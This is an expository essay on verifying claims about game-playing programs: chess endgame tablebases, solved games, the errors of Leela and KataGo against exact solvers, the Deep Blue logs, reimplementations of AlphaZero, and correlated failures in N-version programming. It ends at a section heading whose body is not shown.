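Joe Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, which reports that agreement, set a stricter standard. Hurd, then at Oxford, translated the official laws of chess into logic and derived his tables inside HOL4, a proof-checking program like Lean. In a typical theorem, he proved that from one position with Black to move, White can force mate within 15 moves but not within 14.

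Tens of millions of winning positions are too many to list conveniently in a theorem, so Hurd represented them with binary decision diagrams, which Paulson (2022) describes in *BDDs in HOL* as decision trees that share identical parts. To look up a position, the computer runs a series of yes-or-no tests on where the pieces stand and follows the branches to "won" or "not won".

Hurd solved all endings without pawns and with at most four pieces. His readers still have to trust the HOL4 proof checker, as well as the separate software that handled the diagrams and his translation of the rules. He points out that without the requirement that every piece stand on the board, he would have formalised chess on an infinite board. He also proposed testing other tables against the verified ones by sampling positions and comparing totals. A later project, emarzion's *Formally verified tablebase generator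 in Coq*, took up the idea with a different proof checker.

Few people will recheck a whole seven-piece endgame table, but anyone can check a single entry by looking up all the positions one move away. This check works only if the entries for those positions are right, so a sceptic would have to keep checking, move by move, until checkmate, or rebuild the table.

### Whole games

A game is *strongly solved* if a computer can give the true value of every position in it. It is *weakly solved* if a computer has a strategy that guarantees each player the right result from the starting position. A weak solution can leave out positions that arise only after its own side has made a mistake.

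In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw with perfect play. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. They built tables for all positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and searched forwards from the starting position until the lines needed for the proof reached the tables. This is a weak solution, which means it covers perfect play from the starting position but not from every possible position. An outsider with enough computers can rebuild the tables, and Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, had finished his own ten-piece set in 2005. The forward search needs a separate check, because a single missing reply would leave a gap in the proof.

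In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced that Othello is also a draw. Othello has roughly 10^28 positions, far too many for a table. Takizawa started with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 of them and guessed their results. If all the guesses were right, the starting position had to be a draw.

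To prove the guesses, a modified version of Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching each to the end of the game. Whenever a result differed from the estimate, Takizawa worked out which further positions he needed to solve. All 2,587 guesses proved correct. The estimates determined only which positions to solve, so a bad estimate could waste computing time but could not invalidate the proof. He also had to solve positions in which one side seemed far ahead, and these took up much of the computing time.

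Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, which would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years at the speed Takizawa reports. But he published the code and the results, and each of the 1.5 billion subproblems takes such a core half a minute on average, so an outsider could recheck a thousand of them overnight. That would probably reveal a widespread fault but would almost certainly miss an isolated one. Rechecking with Edax would also repeat any bug in Edax. Takizawa concedes that he can't rule out hardware faults, although most of the work ran on machines with error-correcting memory. He considers it extremely unlikely that an error would change the result.

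Much less of Go has been solved. In 2002 Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5-by-5 board, where Black can start in the centre and take all 25 points. Anyone can repeat a search of that size on a home computer, as long as their program uses the same rule about repeated positions as van der Werf's. For the full 19-by-19 board, exact solvers exist only for endgames with a special structure.

### Go stones that nobody can capture

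One kind of claim about ordinary Go has a short proof, namely that certain stones are safe. In 1976 the computer scientist David Benson published a fast procedure for finding stones that the opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes for the rest of the game.

For Black's stones, it begins with the connected chains and the regions they enclose. A region may contain empty points and white stones. It is *vital* to a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The procedure is:

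1. List all of Black's chains and all the regions they enclose.
2. Delete every chain that has fewer than two vital regions on the list.
3. Delete every region that borders a deleted chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

White can't capture any chain that remains. Suppose he could, and consider the first one he captures. He has to fill all of its liberties, including every empty point in two vital regions. Since he plays one stone at a time, he has to fill one of those regions completely before the other. But the stones in the filled region would have no liberties, because the chains around it are all still on the board. Most rulesets forbid a move that leaves one's own stones without liberties, so White can never finish. (Rulesets that allow such moves need a slightly stricter definition of a vital region.)

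The final list is a proof, and a Go player can check it by eye. The player only has to confirm that each chain on the list has two vital regions and that no deleted chain borders those regions.

Most groups that players call alive fail this test, because they survive only if their owner answers an attack. Early in a game, the procedure usually finds nothing. Even when it succeeds, it shows that certain stones are safe, which doesn't show that the last move was sound.

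### How often strong programs go wrong

When the true values are known, researchers can count a program's errors, or unsound moves. Even the best human players make a noticeable number of errors in tablebase positions, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016).

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on every legal position in nine endings with three or four pieces, except positions where all moves lead to the same result. They compared a strong network with one from the beginning of training, each with and without search. Leela only had to find a sound move, not the quickest win.

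In the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million test positions, the mistakes add up as follows:

| Network | Policy network alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network with a small search erred about once in 29,000 positions. It made no mistakes in positions with three pieces. More than half of the 714 mistakes came from the ending in which each side has a king and one pawn. In won positions of that ending, raising the search from 400 to 1,600 visits cut the error rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70,000.

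Search occasionally made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, a pawn advance wins and a king move only draws. The policy network gave the pawn advance a slightly higher probability, but the value network rated the position after the king move higher, and Leela chose the king move at every search size up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits, the search was deep enough to find the win, and the average evaluation of the pawn advance jumped. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 visits to stop choosing a drawing move.

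Haque and colleagues counted mirror images as one position, so their totals don't show whether Leela treats equivalent boards alike. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) examined that question. The endings they tested are also the easiest ones. Haque's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), extended the work to five-piece endings. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of those were far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with a deep search.

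Stockfish's network also makes mistakes. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs in 17 endings, mostly without search and with both set to a rating of about 2850. Stockfish erred in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela. When White had a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87 percent of Stockfish's errors came in positions where White could have taken the pawn, a move few human players would miss. A search of 400 positions removed most of the errors in the four cases the researchers tried.

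These errors seldom change the result of Stockfish's games. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user called Jouni posted a test in which Stockfish without tablebases played 50,000 fast games against Stockfish with the six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.82 percent, which is close enough to 50 that the difference could be chance. But its opponent was nearly the same program and may overlook the same opportunities.

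Composed positions are harder. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a puzzle with a forced checkmate, and Leela had not found it after searching 60 million positions. One capture took up 92.5 percent of the search. The policy network had given that capture about twice the prior probability of the check on f6.

In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal computed the true value of every position in awari, an African seed-sowing game. According to Husna and Müller, the top two programs had chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time. Experts had thought these programs were almost perfect because they beat every available opponent.

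### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller made the same kind of measurement in Go, using 22 endgame problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, most of the board is already settled, and White moves next and wins by half a point with perfect play. A solver that works region by region can find the exact result, even when the solution takes more than 60 moves.

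KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 percent of the original problems without search, and in 74 percent with 100 visits. When the researchers repeatedly doubled the search, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

In one problem, only one move wins. KataGo's estimated win rate stayed below 0.4 for every move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move. In another problem, a short search chose a winning move, but a longer one did not. KataGo gave the winning and losing moves such similar values that its choice depended partly on luck.

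KataGo also played out won endgames against the solver, with 500 visits a move. In a set of 126 positions derived from nine of the problems, it kept the win 90.8 percent of the time. The outcome of these positions depends on tiny differences that seldom decide a real game, so the figure doesn't measure how often KataGo errs in general. But the results show that more visits don't reliably correct a mistake, even in endgames that another program solves exactly.

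### Certain but unexplained

The longest wins in the tables show that a proof can explain very little. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes an eight-piece position that White wins in 584 moves. This figure does not account for the fifty-move rule, so in an ordinary game Black could claim a draw long before the end. Whether the position is a win or a draw therefore depends on which rules the table uses.

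The longest forced mate with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves. In 1991, Lewis Stiller published wins of more than 200 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through them and concluded that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) cites the English grandmaster John Nunn's studies of endgame tables as evidence that perfect play can look "foreign and outright weird".

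A tablebase can show a player why a different move fails. It gives the reply that defeats that move, then the reply to his next attempt, and so on to the end of the game. But it doesn't give him a general idea that he could use in other positions.

People can sometimes find such ideas by studying the tables. Nunn wrote three books on endgames this way, and some of what he found is useful to human players. In other cases, people know only the right move. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could save a difficult ending on move 66 only by putting his bishop in the corner, on h1. Lichess reports that it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The new eight-piece tables confirm it with a single lookup, but players still have to work out for themselves why the bishop belongs in the corner.

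## Rerunning and rebuilding a program

Tablebases cover only the last stage of a chess game, and nothing comparable exists for ordinary Go positions. In positions without a tablebase, a sceptic can still ask whether the program chose the move itself, as Kasparov did about Deep Blue in 1997.

### The Deep Blue logs

Kasparov won the first game of the match. He lost the second, in which Deep Blue played slow, positional chess of a kind he thought no machine could manage. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that analysts on the internet soon found he had resigned in a drawn position. He could have saved the game by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. (Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* is more cautious and calls the position "possibly drawn".)

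After the third game, Garry Kasparov suggested that human players might have made some of Deep Blue's moves. In the second game, the machine had moved its bishop to e4, a move he believed only the world's top players could find, but it had then allowed what he considered an easy draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought an ordinary search could explain both moves. Deep Blue normally took three minutes a move but spent about 15 on the bishop move. It had first preferred a queen move that won material, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get a good position in return. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that position. The perpetual check, which Kasparov also missed, lay a few turns deeper than the search could reach.

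Kasparov could not test this explanation without the printouts of the search, and he asked IBM for them. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed on the last weekend of the match to leave a copy with a neutral party, but said after the final game that it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Schaeffer and Plaat didn't doubt the integrity of the match officials, but they conceded that IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match's sponsor, and was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial.

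Kasparov challenged IBM to a rematch with an independent organiser. He also wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against someone else in the presence of his representative. IBM retired the machine instead, and later published the match logs on its website. They list the moves the search considered, with scores and expected replies, and nobody has found proof of human help in them. But IBM had held the files until then and could have edited them. A copy given to a neutral party straight after each game would have been much better evidence.

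The logs could also have corrected a different mistake. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* repeats a legend that programming glitches produced one move in the first game and another in the second. Schaeffer and Plaat's account makes a glitch an unlikely explanation for the bishop move in the second game. The story about the first game has a better source in Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, who told Nate Silver that a bug had made the program play a random rook move near the end. According to Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Kasparov's team looked for a reason behind this move, though there was none, and decided that Deep Blue must have calculated more than 20 moves ahead.

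### Why a second run can give a different move

Nobody outside IBM could run Deep Blue. KataGo is free to download, so anyone can rerun it on a position and see whether it picks the same move. A different move doesn't prove deception, because the program can choose differently from one run to the next.

Rerunning a program can give a different result if its search is limited by time. In 20 seconds, a program completes more visits on a fast, idle computer than on a slow or busy one. Programs also often keep part of the search tree from earlier moves, which a fresh search from the same position won't have.

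Parallel search is another reason a rerun can produce a different move. A strong program runs many threads that explore the tree at the same time, and the result depends on which thread finishes first. In the worked example of the PUCT formula, move A scores 0.588 and move B scores 0.589. Suppose one thread starts exploring B. Until it returns, the program counts a provisional loss for B, called a *virtual loss*, to keep the other threads from all exploring the same branch. This lowers B's average from 0.58 to about 0.55, so a second thread that arrives now will choose A. But if the first thread has just returned with a value of 0.60, B still scores 0.589, and the second thread will choose B. After thousands of such choices, the two runs have different trees and may choose different final moves when the candidates are close. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes 32 processors working in parallel, so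 even IBM might not have been able to repeat a close decision exactly.

The arithmetic can also vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the 16-bit format that graphics cards often use for neural networks, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice gives 2048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of positions at once. KataGo also normally rotates or reflects the board at random before running the network.

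A programmer can remove most of these differences by using one thread, a fixed number of visits, a fixed source of random numbers, and the same hardware and software. These settings make the search much slower, so they are unsuitable for a match. A sceptic can instead repeat the search many times. If the disputed move appears in 30 of 100 runs, the program plausibly chose it. If the move never appears with the same settings, the sceptic has grounds for suspicion.

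### Cryptographic proof that a network produced an output

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular network produced a particular output, without anyone repeating the run. Fortune (2023) profiled Modulus Labs, a startup founded to make such proofs for machine learning. One of its projects was a chess game called Leela vs the World. RyanCao7's published code, *leela_vs_world*, includes a chess-playing network, a prover for that network, and blockchain programs that run the game and handle votes and bets. Bettors have a reason to care whether the operator has secretly substituted a different player.

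In outline, a proof of this type works as follows:

1. Before the game, the operator publishes a *commitment* to the network's weights. This is a short number computed from them, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that give the same number.
2. The operator runs the network on the position and records every intermediate result. The run consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which the operator carries out on rounded whole numbers.
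3. The prover encodes these results as polynomials. Certain equations between the polynomials hold only if every step was correct and the weights match the commitment.
4. The operator commits to the polynomials, and only then does the checker test the equations at a random point.

Checking the equation at one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a billion and there are 10^76 points to choose from, a false equation passes with probability at most 10^-67. Checking takes far less computation than running the network did. A zero-knowledge proof also lets the operator keep the weights secret.

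Making the proof takes much more computing than running the network. One run gives only the priors and a value for one position, so a proof that KataGo's search chose a move would have to cover thousands of runs and the rules that combined them.

A zero-knowledge proof, like a Lean check, covers only the exact statement it was built for. In *What a ZK proof proves (and what it doesn't)*, 0xsoftboi describes a flaw in their own blockchain chess program. An attacker could have stolen any game in progress with a valid proof, because the program tied the proof to the wrong statement.

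Even a correctly designed proof doesn't show whether the move is good. A network with random weights would play terribly, but its operator could still prove that the network produced every move.

### Programs rebuilt from the papers

DeepMind described AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, but outsiders had neither the source code nor the trained weights, as Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) note in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*. To test DeepMind's claims, outsiders had to write and train a new program from the description, called a *reimplementation*. This was easier with AlphaGo Zero because it didn't need a collection of human games.

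Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, began Leela Zero in 2017 and followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely. Contributors donated time on their graphics cards to train it, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Leela Chess Zero grew out of this project and also used volunteers. Its design started close to AlphaZero's but has since diverged. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues study a version built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

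Facebook's researchers built the program ELF OpenGo. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a faithful version of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, apart from details that DeepMind had left unclear and changes to suit ordinary hardware. A group of Go enthusiasts wrote Minigo with computing resources from Google. According to the project page, they wanted to reproduce DeepMind's methods as faithfully as possible, not to build the strongest program. The workshop paper *Minigo* (2019) reports the outcome.

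David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street built KataGo to find more efficient ways to train. He kept the basic loop of self-play and search but added many improvements, including predictions of the score. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduced the project, and the firm's *Updates and a New Run* described a longer training run in June 2019.

| Program | Training | Strength reached | Source |
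|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Donated computers, more than a year | Top level | Jane Street |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 graphics cards for self-play, 16 days | Superhuman after 9 days | Tian and colleagues |
| Minigo | 800 of Google's TPU chips, 10 days | Even with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | *Minigo* |
| Leela Chess Zero | Donated computers, several months | Beat a grandmaster in April 2018 | Tanksley and Wunsch |
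| KataGo (June 2019) | Up to 28 graphics cards, 19 days | About the strength of ELF OpenGo | Jane Street |

Training KataGo took at most 532 GPU-days, compared with about 32,000 for ELF OpenGo's self-play on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo in one match under equal time limits.

ELF OpenGo is best known for beating four professionals 20–0, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth in the world. The program took about 50 seconds a move, and the humans had no time limit. But a prototype played these games, and nobody can reproduce it because the team changed the code while training it. The team later trained the published network from scratch. By the end of training, that network was winning about 60 percent of games against the prototype, so Tian and colleagues inferred that it was superhuman too.

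The rebuilt programs were also not entirely independent of one another. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably sped up its learning. If two of these programs agree on a move, one may have learned it from the other.

### Missing details and hidden bugs

DeepMind's papers did not give every setting. Tian and colleagues could not find the constant c in the PUCT formula, so they tried several values and settled on 1.5. They also had to guess the size of the virtual loss, and chose 1. When they played that version against others, a version with a value of 0.1 won 22 percent of the games and one with a value of 5 won 30 percent.

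The Minigo team recorded many mistakes in *Results*, its log of training runs. The first run, on a 9-by-9 board, used a faulty version of batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a useful range. The program improved rapidly anyway. The team was shocked at how well it worked when parts of the code were "absolutely wrong", and found that success on the small board didn't mean the code was ready for the full one.

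On the 19-by-19 board, the team had to correct the faulty step in both the value and policy parts of the network. They had also scheduled a change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights, at a point that was wrong by a factor of ten. In a later run, a data-handling bug caused the network to train on effectively random noise. Before finding the cause, the team noticed that the network gave very different values to rotated copies of the same board.

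Another run stalled after the team reduced the learning rate. The value network eventually did worse than random guessing on games kept out of training. The team suspected poorly shuffled data, too few new games and an unsuitable learning rate, among other things, but did not find a definite cause.

A program can therefore become strong even with bugs in its code, and a reimplementation can fail even when the published method is sound. Minigo's early failures were poor evidence against DeepMind's method, but its eventual success is good evidence for it.

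### The ladders

AlphaGo Zero's difficulty with ladders also appeared in other teams' programs. Minigo showed no sign of it on the 9-by-9 board, perhaps because ladders there are short. On the full board, the problem lasted to the end of an early training run, and Minigo's results on a public server depended on whether its opponents could exploit it.

Tian and colleagues measured how often ELF OpenGo misplayed ladders. They took 100 games in which a ladder had been decisive, extracted the key position from each, and added rotated and mirrored copies. They then tested the network on these positions throughout training. The error rate fluctuated sharply. It tended to fall while the learning rate stayed the same, rise after each reduction, and then fall again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits reduced the errors, but some remained even late in training.

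The researchers suspected that the type of network was to blame. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This suits local patterns, but the outcome of a ladder can depend on a single stone in the opposite corner. They thought the network was memorising particular ladders instead of learning to read them.

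In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum contributor tested seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of training. One early network explored the ladder chase, but in many of its variations the attacker threatened the stones from the wrong side.

Several teams ran into this weakness, so it probably comes from the method rather than from a bug in one program. ELF OpenGo still won all its games against the professionals. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during those games, partly because of ladder mistakes, but its opponents could not hold on to the advantage.

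### The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish

People rebuilding a chess program could test it against Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human and which anyone could run. Go had no comparable program. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Both sides had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for deciding when to spend more time. It ran on 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. It was a year-old version with no opening book or endgame tables. AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips, which made the hardware hard to compare. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said the result was not particularly meaningful.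 DeepMind released only ten of the games.

DeepMind's paper in *Science* a year later answered most of these objections. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of the thinking time.

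The hardware was still unequal in the new match, and DeepMind still ran the match and did not release the program. Leela Chess Zero gave outsiders a way to test the method without relying on DeepMind. In February 2019 it won a cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship, which DeepMind did not control. By the final of the championship's 21st season, it was rated 3623 and Stockfish 3639, according to *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish*. These results support the claim that a program trained by self-play could compete with the best conventional one, although they can't confirm the exact score of AlphaZero's match.

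### What a successful rebuild confirms

The rebuilt programs show that DeepMind's method works. Different teams, on different hardware, trained programs from random weights to a very high level without using human games. DeepMind had more computing power, so it very likely reached the strength it claimed.

The exact figures are harder to check. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss point out that training curves are so difficult to reproduce that reviewers have to trust the published ones, and they propose that researchers release the original experimental data. One of Minigo's developers explained in *LZ's progression* (2019) that you can't directly compare ratings from separate training runs.

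Ratings from self-play can be misleading even within a single run. The usual method compares each network with the one before it, so the rating rises whenever a network beats its predecessor, even if it does worse against older networks. Tian and colleagues found a period in which ELF OpenGo got weaker by a broader measure, but the self-play rating did not show it. Coulom (2021) argues in *CGOS source on github* that the statistical model behind such ratings is wrong when different kinds of program play each other.

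Rerunning or rebuilding a program doesn't show whether a particular move is sound. A rebuilt program has its own weights, so its evaluation of AlphaGo's move 37 is a new estimate. If it chooses a different move, we still don't know which program is right, and even if it chooses the same one, both may have the same blind spot. KataGo, for example, misjudged ring-shaped groups despite its superhuman strength.

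Wu's work on one famous Go problem shows how little a strong program can settle about a difficult position. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, asks for the best result with Black to play. People have spent years on it and written books about it. Go programs, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, almost completely failed to analyze it correctly because it combines unusual shapes with huge fights in which a single liberty matters.

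Wu trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70 percent of its self-play games from the problem or its variations. He didn't tell it which moves people thought were best. It found one of the strangest moves in the main human solution only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves. The best known human line had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's line had White winning by one or two.

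Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves but was not conclusive. In some variations, KataGo's estimates changed a lot when Wu played the line out, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on a move. Wu published the network so that others could study the problem, and asked how reliably a second training run would give the same answer.

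## What it shows when independent programs agree

A doubtful move looks better if a second strong program also chooses it, but less so if the two programs often make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they began using separately written programs to check each other in aircraft and on railways.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

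John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that the failures were independent. They suspected that people make mistakes at the same difficult points even when they work alone. They tested this with 27 students at the two universities and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

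Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

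Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. The shared faults all involved students from both universities, so talk between classmates can't explain them.

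Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They said the programs came from a casual class project, with too little testing and none of the strict rules the method requires. In their own study of flight-control software, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that two different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't measure joint failures. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the six versions little room to differ.

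The reply is one side's account of a bitter quarrel, but it cites a NASA experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* tested 20 programs from four universities. The programmers followed a method close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and the programs' failures were again not independent.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, voting would have cut it to about 1 in a million if they had failed independently.

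### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such a result could come about. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on it. Now pick two of the programs at random. On that one input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

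P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much θ differs across inputs. The first term on the right is the figure that independence predicts. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

Suppose two programs each fail with probability 0.5 on the same 1 percent of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail together on 0.0025 percent. They actually fail together on 0.5² × 1 percent, or 0.25 percent, which is a hundred times as high, because once one program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the other program fails on it with probability 0.5.

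In this model, the teams never copy each other, but many Go programs follow the same DeepMind papers, and Leela Zero trained partly on ELF OpenGo's data. These programs may therefore fail on the same positions more often than the positions' difficulty alone would explain.

### What an agreed move is worth

The formula counts every case where both programs fail, even if their wrong answers differ. When two Go programs agree on a bad move, they must have made the same mistake.

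Suppose two programs each err in 5 percent of hard positions and, for now, that each position has only one sound move. In one case, their errors are independent and spread evenly over five tempting bad moves. In the other, both programs make the same mistake in 4 percent of positions, and each errs alone in another 1 percent.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both play the sound move | 90.25% | 94% |
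| Both play the same bad move | 0.05% | 4% |
| The programs disagree | 9.7% | 2% |
| Share of agreed moves that are bad | 0.06% | 4% |

Agreement reduces the chance of a bad move from 5 percent to about 0.06 percent if the two programs' errors are independent, but only to about 4 percent if they share errors, in which case the second program adds almost nothing. The programs with shared errors also agree more often, 98 percent of the time instead of 90, so the pair that agrees more often is the less reliable check.

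These percentages are invented, and nobody can replace them with measured ones for ordinary Go positions, because that would require a large set of hard positions with known sound moves. Butler and Finelli raise a similar problem for safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the programs have to be extremely reliable.

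### Why disagreement is hard to read

In both columns of the table, when the programs disagree, each is wrong about half the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but only because in this example each position has only one sound move.

Suppose instead that every position has three sound moves, and a program that avoids error is equally likely to play any of them. Two perfect programs would then disagree two-thirds of the time. Two programs that each err independently in 5 percent of positions would disagree about 70 percent of the time. A disagreement would raise the chance that a given program had erred from 5 percent to only 7 percent.

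Programs may also disagree because they are designed to maximise different things. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, while KataGo also takes the score into account. In an interview by Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes KataGo's mode for handicap games, in which the program plays as if its opponent searched less than it does. It therefore chooses aggressive moves that a stronger opponent would punish. Such a move can suit the game being played but still be bad advice for someone studying the position.

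An observer can also misread a program's goal. In the first game in Seoul, KataGo opened with a strange move. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo took this to mean that the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, and he defended too much. Morse had also believed that the handicap mode was on, but later said the organisers had turned some of its features down.

### Later programs on moves 37 and 78

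A contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37?* who identifies himself as KataGo's main developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives AlphaGo's move 37 a prior probability of about 25 percent. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good.

The developer knows the program extremely well, but he gives no win rates or visit counts. Another contributor, who says he is not an expert player, calls move 37 very good but not optimal according to later programs. AI Sensei reported in 2019 that KataGo preferred to make one exchange first, which is consistent with both accounts. Together, these accounts suggest that move 37 was sound but not the only sound move.

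AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 came from a policy network that had learned to predict human experts. A network that learned from its own games gives the move a prior of 25 percent, making it an obvious candidate that needs no deep search to find.

Both programs choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with a value network trained on self-play games, so KataGo's support for move 37 is not fully independent evidence. The developer says that programs of this kind are strongest in quiet positions with many reasonable options and weakest in long, sharp fights, where a top professional can still sometimes calculate better. It is therefore encouraging that move 37 was a quiet move. But an opponent can expose mistakes in a sharp fight by punishing them, while people would have great difficulty finding out if every strong program slightly misjudged the same kind of quiet position.

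The evidence on Lee's move 78 is weaker, consisting of one amateur's trial and a short note without figures. In the forum post *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, the amateur ran a small, early Leela Zero network on the position. It never considered the move in 5 million playouts, and it gave AlphaGo, playing Black, a win rate of more than 80 percent. When the amateur played the move for White, Leela Zero chose the same replies as AlphaGo up to move 83. He then let the program play both sides, and Black won. The note, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), says that KataGo would also have kept a comfortable lead for Black.

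If these programs are right, White's position was already lost before move 78, and the move was good because it gave AlphaGo a problem it failed to solve.

A contributor to another forum's thread of the same title (2018) reports that Kim Myungwan, a professional of the top rank, thought the move failed if Black answered at L10. AlphaGo answered at K10 instead, on move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis called move 79 a mistake soon after the game. Leela Zero also chose K10. If Kim was right, two separately built programs agreed on an inferior move, and a human found the better one. The mistake may not have been decisive, since Leela Zero still won as Black after playing K10.

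### How often language models make the same mistake

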